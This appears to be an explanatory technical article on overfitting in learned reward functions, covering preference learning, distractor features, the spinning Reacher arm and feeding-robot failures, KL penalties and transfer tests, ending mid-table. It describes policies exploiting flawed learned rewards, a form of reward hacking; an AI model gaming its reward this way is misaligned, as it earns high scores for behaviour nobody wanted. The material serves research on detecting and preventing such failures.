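# Overfitting of learned reward functions: distractor features, transfer tests and regularisation

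## What a learned reward function is and what it means for one to overfit

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to increase a number that measures how good its results are. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. People can write the rule by hand, or they can train a neural network, called a reward model, to produce the number from examples of human behaviour or judgement. A reward model overfits when it matches its training data by relying on patterns that do not hold elsewhere. A program that optimises the model's output can then earn a high score for behaviour nobody wanted.

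### A robot arm and its true reward

A small standard example is *Reacher*, a simulated two-joint robot arm in Gymnasium, a public library of test environments. One end of the arm is fixed, and the free end, the fingertip, should get close to a target placed at random. At every step the program receives the state, which consists of ten numbers: the cosines and sines of the two joint angles, the target's two coordinates, the two angular velocities, and the fingertip's offset from the target along each axis. The program responds with an action, which is a pair of torques, one for each joint. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions from one attempt, which lasts 50 steps in this task.

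The reward at each step is

$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert_2 \;-\; 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the pair of torques. The first term is the distance to the target and the second charges the arm for using force, so the best possible reward is zero. This formula is the *true reward* of the task: the function that says what is actually wanted. In a simulation the designers have it in front of them.

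For most tasks nobody has such a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds that people want agents to respect social norms, which are hard to put into a formula. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the work also grows with the number of tasks, because a general-purpose robot needs separate criteria for each new one.

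Having a language model write the reward function does not reliably help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. Even when the model was given a very specific description of the true reward, its functions often failed to match it. Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, are now the standard reward for training language models themselves, but Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that learned rewards remain valuable for open-ended work like counselling or fiction, where no program can verify quality.

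### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reward functions can be learned from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and an algorithm infers which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. This ambiguity matters because a learned reward is supposed to carry over to new circumstances, where copying the expert's actions may fail. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier theory showing that demonstrations in a single environment determine only part of the reward, however many the learner collects. Demonstrations under two sufficiently different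 sets of dynamics can be enough to determine the rest. By choosing the dynamics under which to request demonstrations, their method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

The other main source is preference comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two trajectories. This works for tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. They also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more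 easily than consistent scores.

A comparison supplies a single verdict on a whole clip, while a reward model has to return a number for every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$ equal the difference in their total rewards:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp r(\tau_B)}{\exp r(\tau_A) + \exp r(\tau_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)\big)} ,$$

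where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along trajectory $\tau$.

Suppose the fingertip averages 0.14 metres from the target in trajectory $A$ and 0.10 metres in trajectory $B$, and the torque penalty totals 0.5 in each. Over 50 steps, the total reward is $-7.0 - 0.5 = -7.5$ for $A$ and $-5.0 - 0.5 = -5.5$ for $B$. The difference is 2, so $P(B \succ A) = 1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model therefore picks the worse trajectory about 12 times in 100.

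To fit a reward model $r_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, one minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the surprise of each label under the model's own predictions:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(\text{winner},\,\text{loser})} \log P_\theta(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser}) .$$

If the network assigned the totals above, a label in favour of $B$ would add $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$ to the loss and a label in favour of $A$ would add 2.13. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the loss when the trajectories are equally long, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The loss also depends only on total rewards, and a label does not identify which of the 50 steps made $B$ better, or which of the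 inputs at each step. The network has to infer that from many comparisons, and its output for unfamiliar states is extrapolation.

Real labellers also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who use the Bradley–Terry model themselves, call the assumption limiting.

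### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run three processes side by side:

1. The policy produces trajectories, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and its new version goes back to the policy.

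As the policy changes, the clips change too, so people judge its new behaviour. A simpler version collects and labels trajectories once, fits a reward model to them, freezes it, and then optimises a policy. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

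The one-pass version is convenient for studying failures because the reward model stays fixed. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on Reacher and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on their arm. They added varying amounts of random action to an expert policy to get 324 trajectories of very different quality, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They then fitted a network with two hidden layers and trained a policy on its output for a million steps. Because they had the true reward, they could check both the reward model and the resulting policy.

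### Two senses of overfitting

In the narrow and more familiar sense, a model overfits when it memorises chance details of its training sample. It then orders its training comparisons well but has lower held-out accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons from the same distribution that it orders correctly.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, and option 1 with option 3 once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 3 wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the loss keeps falling as the model scores option 3 further above option 1, so no finite gap minimises it. A policy that maximises the learned reward then picks option 3, whose true reward is 0. A milder problem occurs in large language models, where the paper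 cites earlier findings that a reward model's test loss can get worse after one pass through the data. Accuracy may hold up better than loss. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in language-model training, five passes did not significantly lower accuracy. The two measures can diverge because the loss penalises growing confidence in a wrong answer, while accuracy depends only on which answer is ranked higher.

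In the broad sense, a model overfits when it relies on a pattern that holds throughout the training distribution but not outside it. Held-out accuracy stays high because held-out comparisons come from the same distribution and contain the same pattern. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that classifies pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns to use position, so it classifies similar pictures correctly but performs at chance once the shapes move. The researchers call features that fail on new data of the same kind "overfitting features" and features that fail only on data of a different kind "shortcut features".

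Tien and colleagues' results contain both. The last two columns show how often policies succeeded at the task when trained on the learned reward and when trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 0.955 | 0.939 | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 10% | 83% |
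| Feeding | 780 | 0.976 | 0.891 | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0% | 97% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 0.954 | 0.928 | 1% | 97% |

With 780 comparisons, the two care tasks show a clear gap between training and held-out accuracy. With 52,326, the gap has mostly closed, and on Reacher the model is slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons than on its training data. Tien and colleagues conclude that the model does not overfit, which is correct in the narrow sense. The policies still fail, and on Reacher the arm spins instead of reaching. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for high held-out accuracy combined with poor true reward once a policy optimises the model.

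A bad policy alone does not identify the problem, because narrow overfitting can also produce one, as the three-option example shows, and so can a failed reinforcement learning run. Tien and colleagues rule out a failed run by comparing policies' scores under the learned reward. On Reacher, the failed policy trained on the learned reward scores 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward scores 3.4. The optimiser therefore worked, but the learned reward scored the worse behaviour higher.

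The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedies for overfitting act on the narrow kind. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and collecting more comparisons of the same sort all limit how closely a model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Tien and colleagues had already stopped early and tuned a weight penalty on validation data, and the failures in the table still occurred. More data raised success on Feeding from 6% to 60%, perhaps because the larger set contained states that the smaller one missed, but it barely helped on itch scratching. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that shortcuts persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

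Fixing the broad kind of overfitting requires something that the training distribution lacks, such as trajectories from conditions where the misleading pattern no longer holds, a decision to remove certain inputs, or feedback that includes the labeller's reasons. Dropout (randomly switching off units or inputs during training) and ensembles (combining the outputs of several reward models) add no such information. If they help, they do so by favouring a better function among the many that fit the data equally well, or by revealing where those functions disagree.

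### Causal features and distractors

An input is a *causal feature* if the true reward depends on it and a *distractor feature* if it does not. If $x$ denotes the causal features and $z$ the distractors, the true reward satisfies $r(x, z) = r(x, z')$ for any two values $z$ and $z'$, and a sound reward model should too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets this condition for language models, where $z$ includes the length and style of an answer. In Reacher, the causal features are the fingertip's offset from the target and the two torques. The other eight of the twelve inputs are distractors, and they consist of the joint angles, angular velocities and target coordinates.

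Whether a feature is causal depends on what else is in the input. Joint angles and target coordinates together determine the offset, so removing the offset from the state would make the angles causal.

Distractors can be independent noise or correlated cues. Independent noise, such as random values from a broken sensor, matches the labels only by chance. The coincidence fades as comparisons accumulate and does not repeat in held-out data, so this noise mainly causes narrow overfitting. A correlated cue varies with the reward throughout the training distribution, so collecting more of the same data only reinforces the association. Elapsed time is an example from robotics. Liang and colleagues note that a common test of reward models checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher, and any score that rises with time passes it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented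 Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that chooses between boxes. If colour and size always go together in training, the comparisons fit either attribute equally well, and a robot whose reward model has learned the wrong one may pick a small red box when the person wanted the large blue one.

A reward model can also go wrong on causal features. In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. In nearly all of Tien and colleagues' training trajectories, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position and the distance rise and fall together. The reward model learned the signed difference, so it gives an even higher score to a spoon that goes past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing the distractor features did not help on this task because the true reward depends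 on the input that misled the model.

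## How irrelevant features enter a learned reward

A distractor feature correlates with the preference labels in the training data, perhaps only slightly, so minimising the loss gives it a small weight in the reward model. This hardly changes held-out accuracy, because the feature varies little across the training trajectories. But a policy that optimises the reward model can push the feature far outside its training range, until its contribution outweighs everything else in the reward despite its small weight.

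### A worked example

Take an invented reward model for a robot arm:

$$\hat r = 1.0 \times \text{closeness} + 0.05 \times \text{spin speed}.$$

The true reward depends only on closeness, which runs from 0 to 1. In the training data, spin speed stays below 2 and adds at most 0.1 to the learned reward, so no behaviour in the training range can score above 1.1. A policy that spins at 100 gains 5 from spin alone. Any speed above 22 scores more than 1.1, even if the fingertip never comes near the target.

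Held-out comparisons barely reveal this. Suppose each comparison is between two single moments, and closeness and spin speed vary uniformly and independently over their training ranges. The model misorders a pair only when the two moments differ in closeness by less than 0.1 and the arm spins enough faster in the worse one to make up the difference. That happens in about 3% of pairs, so held-out accuracy is about 97%. The correlation between learned and true reward is 0.995. If the arm tended to spin faster when it was close to the target, accuracy would be even higher.

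The true reward may start to fall only late in optimisation. At first the policy can gain most by moving the fingertip towards the target, so the learned and true rewards rise together. Once the fingertip is there, only spin can raise the learned reward further, and if fast spinning throws the fingertip off the target, the true reward falls.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric version of this account. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is a weighted sum of the entries, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser starting inside the solid moves in the direction that raises the proxy (the imperfect reward) fastest. The true reward also rises if this direction is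 less than 90 degrees from the direction that raises the true reward fastest. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

They tested this in small simulated environments on random pairs of reward functions, blending the two in each pair to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The proxies came from random numbers rather than human judgements, so this figure is not an estimate of how often learned rewards fail. But the result shows that a wrong reward function can often be optimised fully without this later fall in the true reward.

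### How the loss gives a distractor weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out when a preference loss gives weight to an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When scores are weighted sums of features, its loss is logistic regression on feature differences. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form for a linear reward model, so the result applies to linear reward models too.

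With one causal feature $x$ and one distractor $z$, write $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ for the winner's value minus the loser's. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_z$ be the averages of these differences, and let $\Sigma_{xx}$, $\Sigma_{zz}$ and $\Sigma_{xz}$ be the averages of $\Delta x^2$, $\Delta z^2$ and $\Delta x\,\Delta z$. As long as the predicted score differences are small, the weights that minimise the expected loss satisfy

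$$\Sigma_{xx} w_x + \Sigma_{xz} w_z = 2\mu_x, \qquad \Sigma_{xz} w_x + \Sigma_{zz} w_z = 2\mu_z .$$

Solving for the distractor's weight gives

$$w_z = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{xx}\,\mu_z - \Sigma_{xz}\,\mu_x)}{\Sigma_{xx}\Sigma_{zz} - \Sigma_{xz}^2} .$$

The distractor can thus gain weight because winners have more of it than losers on average ($\mu_z \neq 0$), which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, or because differences in $z$ correlate with differences in $x$ ($\Sigma_{xz} \neq 0$), which they call leakage. For example, let $\Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{zz} = 1$, $\Sigma_{xz} = 0.5$ and $\mu_x = 0.25$. If $\mu_z = 0.2$, the causal feature gets a weight of 0.4 and the distractor 0.2. If $\mu_z = 0$, winners and losers have the same amount of the distractor on average, but leakage still gives it a weight of −0.33.

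None of these quantities depends on the number of comparisons, so collecting more data of the same kind does not change the weight. Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight is "generically" nonzero whenever either condition holds. The exception occurs when the two terms in the numerator cancel. This requires $\mu_z/\mu_x = \Sigma_{xz}/\Sigma_{xx}$, meaning that winners have exactly as much extra $z$ as its association with $x$ predicts ($\mu_z = 0.125$ in the example). The terms cancel if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the true reward is a weighted sum of the causal features, so unlimited data of that sort would give the distractor no weight. Correlation between a distractor and a causal feature is therefore not enough by itself. A lasting weight also requires something like labellers who respond to the distractor directly, or a true reward that the model's features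 cannot express as a weighted sum. Human preference data probably involve both.

With limited data, an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero weight by chance alone. In the spin example, suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and spin is unrelated to closeness. By the usual formula for logistic regression, the standard error of the spin weight after 2,500 comparisons is about 0.05, which is the same size as the weight in the example. The error is as likely to be negative as positive, but a model with many distractors has many such errors. Four times as many comparisons would only halve the standard error, while the policy multiplies whatever error remains by 100 instead of by 2.

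Training-data measurements of reliance on distractors understate the danger for the same reason that accuracy does. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measure this reliance as the mean square of the distractors' contribution to score differences over the training distribution. In the spin example this is about 0.002, but the squared contribution between a motionless arm and one spinning at 100 is 25.

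Choosing the model with the best validation score may not help either, and can hurt. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of the blue background that often appears behind a boat in a photograph. The paper proves a trade-off in regression between reliance on such cues and test loss, which implies that relying on them can improve predictions on data like the training data.

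### The spinning arm

Tien and colleagues' experiment shows these stages in a trained neural network. The labels came from the true reward, so they contained no human error. The held-out test used 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories, and the researchers averaged results over three random seeds. Three seeds are few, but the choice of seed is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Reacher, 10% success against 83%.

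The next table compares the policies' scores when the reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons. It adds the tasks *Lunar Lander*, in which a spacecraft must land gently, and *Half Cheetah*, in which a two-legged robot must run. Each pair of scores lists the policy trained on the learned reward first, then the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward |
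|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.943 | −1.4 / −6.3 | −747.1 / 178.6 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.997 | 190.6 / 816.0 | 1,236.7 / 3,446.6 |

In the first four tasks, the learned reward ranks the worse policy higher. In Half Cheetah, it ranks the two policies correctly, and the poor result comes from a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends essentially on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input.

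On Reacher, the arm folds up and spins. The training data included folded arms, which the reward model correctly ranked below arms that reached the target, but it did not include arms folded and spinning very fast. Tien and colleagues measured how the model's output changed with each input and found a slight positive weight on both angular velocities. The weight was no larger than the training data suggested, since the data had a slight bias for states with high reward to also have high velocity. But a spinning arm reaches velocities far beyond those in the training trajectories.

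The model also wrongly rewarded a larger offset from the target along one axis, and it penalised torque on one joint while rewarding it on the other, although the true reward penalises both. The penalised torque was the one that drives the spinning, so the gain from velocity must have outweighed the penalty. More data did not correct these errors. The policy's true reward was −13.3 with 780 comparisons and −11.9 with 7,140, but −42.7 with 52,326.

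Tien and colleagues then removed distractors from the reward model's input. On Reacher, the policy's true reward rose almost linearly with the number removed, and removing all of them improved it drastically. This is the best evidence that the distractors caused the failure, because the trajectories and labels stayed the same. Held-out accuracy also rose slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors, but too little for training to eliminate them. Across all their experiments, which also varied network size and label noise, validation accuracy was a poor predictor of the final policy's performance.

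### Failures that removing distractors does not fix

Removing distractors could not correct the signed-distance error in Feeding, and the comparisons did little to correct it either, because the error appears only behind the mouth. Let $d$ be the signed distance along the line from the front of the face to the back of the head, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Ignoring its other terms, the true reward is $-|d|$. This equals $d$ in front of the mouth, so a model that returns $d$ makes no error on trajectories that stay there. Behind the mouth, at $d = 0.3$ metres, the model returns +0.3 but the true reward is −0.3.

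Tien and colleagues found that the trained network's reward rose at a nearly constant rate, even past the mouth. The training set included states behind the mouth, but it had far fewer low-reward states there than in front, too few to correct this trend. The itch-scratching model had the same error along one axis. It also gave too much weight to the commands to two joints near the end of the arm, which made the robot turn its last segment in circles while staying close to the itch.

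Hiding a causal feature causes a different failure. In another experiment on Feeding, Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the reward model, while the labels still depended on it. Success fell to 4.0%, from 97.3% with all causal features visible. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but did not keep the food on it. The main experiment's starting point was lower, at 60%, but the drop is large from either figure.

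A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. The robot can therefore feed someone without observing the food, provided that the reward used in training takes the food into account. A learned reward model, however, can only be fitted to the labels using the inputs it receives. Here it put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, a joint angle and two components of the action. Features that a designer would call irrelevant can gain weight because they stand in for missing information, so cutting inputs aggressively to remove distractors is also risky.

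In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, the point of contact has moved more than a minimum distance since the previous contact, and the force stays below a limit. The reward model received all the information needed to work this out, including the tool's previous position and force. The policies still failed after Tien and colleagues gave the model more data, a larger network and error-free labels, and removed the distractors. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input, "scratched", indicating whether the robot had just performed a successful scratch.

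They suspect that the network relies on a few variables that correlate with reward throughout a trajectory, and so fails to learn a rule in which each variable matters only in combination with others. The learned reward's response to each input stayed roughly constant over time when it should have varied with context, which supports this suspicion. The remedy is awkward for practitioners, because anyone who can program a detector for successful scratches has already done much of the work of writing the reward by hand.

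### When low error guarantees a good policy

These results are for particular networks on particular tasks. A more general question is whether a sufficiently accurate reward model must lead to a good policy. Researchers usually measure a policy's failure by its regret, which is the true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy obtained by optimising the learned reward.

A learned reward can have low average error and still lead to high regret. Let $R$ be the true reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any bad policy, let $V$ be the set of state–action pairs it visits, and let $p$ be the share of training data that falls in $V$. A learned reward that equals 1 in $V$ and $R$ elsewhere has an average error of at most $p$ on the training distribution. Yet no policy can score higher under it than the bad one, so an optimiser may well return the bad policy. If 1% of the training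 data falls in $V$, an average error of 1% does not rule this out.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) develop this argument in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for environments with finitely many states and actions. They also prove that a low enough expected error does guarantee low regret when the training distribution covers every state–action pair. If every pair has a probability of at least $q$ in the training data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of at most $\varepsilon/q$ on any single pair. When the policy's score is an average reward per step, its regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/q$.

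This guarantee is hard to achieve because of the size of $q$. With a million equally likely pairs, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many pairs, so no dataset can cover them all. This is a worst case, because the construction chooses the most harmful reward function consistent with a given error, whereas training does not select for harm. But ordinary training can still produce a harmful reward function, as it did in Reacher.

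Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) reach a related conclusion in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, under assumptions that favour the learner. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. The estimated weights converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, when error is measured along the directions in which the compared options differ. Even so, they construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner collects.

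Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic learner, which assigns each policy the lowest value statistically compatible with the comparisons. A policy whose features the data cover poorly therefore gets a large deduction. With this method, regret in the same four-action problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. The general guarantee requires the data to cover what the best policy does, a much weaker condition than full coverage. But the method needs known features and a linear reward, and for neural networks they can only suggest approximations, such as keeping the policy close to its starting point.

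### Keeping the policy close to the data

If a reward model fails because the policy leaves its training range, an obvious remedy is to penalise the policy for leaving. Tien and colleagues tried this by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell state–action pairs in the reward model's training data from pairs that the optimised policy had visited. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They multiplied this estimate by 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, subtracted the result from the learned reward, and trained the policy again.

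No setting of the penalty helped, and performance got worse. Tien and colleagues had frozen the discriminator before training the policy, so training could produce new behaviour that the discriminator wrongly classified as training data, just as it had produced behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. They suspected that a different version of the penalty would work.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found one that did, though on different tasks. They start from a base policy $\pi_0$ and assume that the learned or hand-written reward $\hat R$ has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward $R$ over the state–action pairs that the base policy visits. Writing $J$ for a policy's average reward and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, they prove that

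$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_0, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \hat R) - J(\pi_0, \hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. It equals 0 when they are identical and 1 when the pairs the new policy visits are, on average, twice as common under that policy as under the base policy. The true reward is certain to improve if the learned reward rises by more than the square-root term.

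If the training data in the spin example is treated as the base policy's behaviour, $r$ is 0.995 and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ is about 0.29. At $\chi^2 = 1$, a gain of more than 0.03 in learned reward then guarantees some gain in closeness, so the high correlation gives strong protection near the data. The theorem covers only policies that visit pairs the base policy sometimes visits, so it gives no protection against a policy that spins at 100.

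Laidlaw and colleagues also use a discriminator to apply the bound, but they keep retraining it as the policy changes, so the policy cannot exploit a blind spot for long. This is the most obvious difference from the failed attempt by Tien and colleagues and may explain the better result. However, the tasks, the rewards and the measure of divergence also differ, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the cause.

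They tested the penalty on a small grid world and on simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. In the insulin simulator, the imperfect reward overweighted the cost of insulin. Optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward from the base policy's −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands). With the penalty, the true reward rose to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the penalty raised the true reward only from −12.3 to −11.2, while training on the true reward gave −2.7.

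The penalty's effect also depends on whether it compares only the policies' actions or also the states they reach. Language models are usually trained with a penalty on changes in the probability of each action. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy by that measure, but the small differences add up and the patient's blood glucose ends far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions did not improve on the base policy in this simulator. For a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt, the two approaches are equivalent, because the answer does not lead to any further state.

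These results support only limited conclusions about learned rewards. Most of the imperfect rewards were hand-written, and the only learned one was a small language reward model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The published scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which can't be identified without the true reward. In practice a designer would have to guess $r$, and a guess that is too high makes the penalty too weak. The theorem compares the new policy with the base policy, not the best possible one, so it is consistent with the finding by Fluri and colleagues that such penalties do not in general prevent high regret.

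Stopping the optimiser early is another way to limit optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that stops when progress on the proxy becomes so slow that some plausible true reward might begin to fall. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper limit on the angle between the learned and the true reward. If the real angle is larger than this limit, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without a stopping rule.

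## Testing a learned reward outside its training conditions

A transfer test evaluates a reward model under conditions that differ from training in a chosen way, so that a misleading pattern in the training data may no longer hold. This gives better evidence of whether the reward is wrong. Held-out accuracy does not show this, and neither do penalties and stopping rules, which only limit the damage a wrong reward can do.

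Good behaviour in the training environment is also weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

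A test can change the reward model's inputs, the environment, or the learner that optimises the reward. Researchers can also examine the reward function without training a policy on it.

### Changing the inputs

The simplest change is to add inputs that are pure noise. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one called NoisyObs. An agent starts in a corner of a square grid and receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the centre cell. It observes its two coordinates, which are the causal features, followed by random numbers redrawn at every step, which are the distractors.

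Freire and colleagues ran the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues on a 7 × 7 grid with between 5 and 500 distractors. They generated the labels from the true reward and used 24 random seeds for each setting. The average return was higher with 50 distractors than with 5 or 500, whereas it would have fallen steadily if distractors only made the causal features harder to find. Adding noise lowered the best result among the 24 runs but made the runs more alike.

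Freire and colleagues suspect that exploration is part of the reason, since the comparisons come from the current policy's trajectories. Suppose the policy reaches a very good cell it has never visited. The predicted reward there is essentially random, so it is probably lower than the predicted reward for a fairly good cell that the model has been trained on. The policy learns to avoid the new cell, and the reward model never gets the comparisons that would correct the error. Random inputs make the policy less predictable, which keeps it exploring, but they also make the true reward harder to recover. With 500 random inputs, the second effect seems to outweigh the first.

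Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They tried three ways to keep the policy exploring: slower policy training, random actions 10% of the time when collecting trajectories for comparison, and a bonus for state–action pairs that were rare in earlier comparisons. All three raised scores on NoisyObs.

A low score on NoisyObs does not prove that the reward model has fitted noise, since poor exploration can produce the same score. A high score shows that the method copes with independent noise, but it is little evidence of how the method handles correlated cues. If the reward model gives the random numbers a small weight, the reward becomes noisier, but the policy has no influence over these numbers and so cannot push them out of range as it can with a robot's spin speed.

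Changing a feature that the reward model may be using is more revealing. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, with reward models trained on data from an expert policy to predict the true reward of individual transitions (single steps from one state to the next). Because the models learned from exact reward values, label errors cannot explain their failures.

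In the first environment, an agent moves through a small grid towards a goal block, which appears at the top left or bottom right. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward matched it closely on the training environment, but it returned 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in the next image and 1 if none was. The two rules agree in training because the block disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

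Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with images they made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the model returned a value close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and placed the agent on the first, it returned a value close to 0. With many blocks in the image, it returned a negative number.

They then built an environment with a goal in both corners and trained a policy there on the old learned reward. The reward's values had changed greatly, to about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, but the policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. This is probably because the learned reward falls as more goal blocks become visible, so covering one of the two still raises it. The same reward would fail badly in an environment with an object that removes all the goal blocks, because the agent would earn reward by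 going to that object.

The second set of tests used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, which show the score on the screen. In Seaquest the displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so a reward model can detect the reward from the change in those pixels. In Breakout the display updates one step later, and the reward model relied mainly on the position of the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's output became very noisy. The next table gives the true returns of policies trained with and without the score on the screen. All the rewards were learned from images that included the score.

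| Game | Score on screen | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
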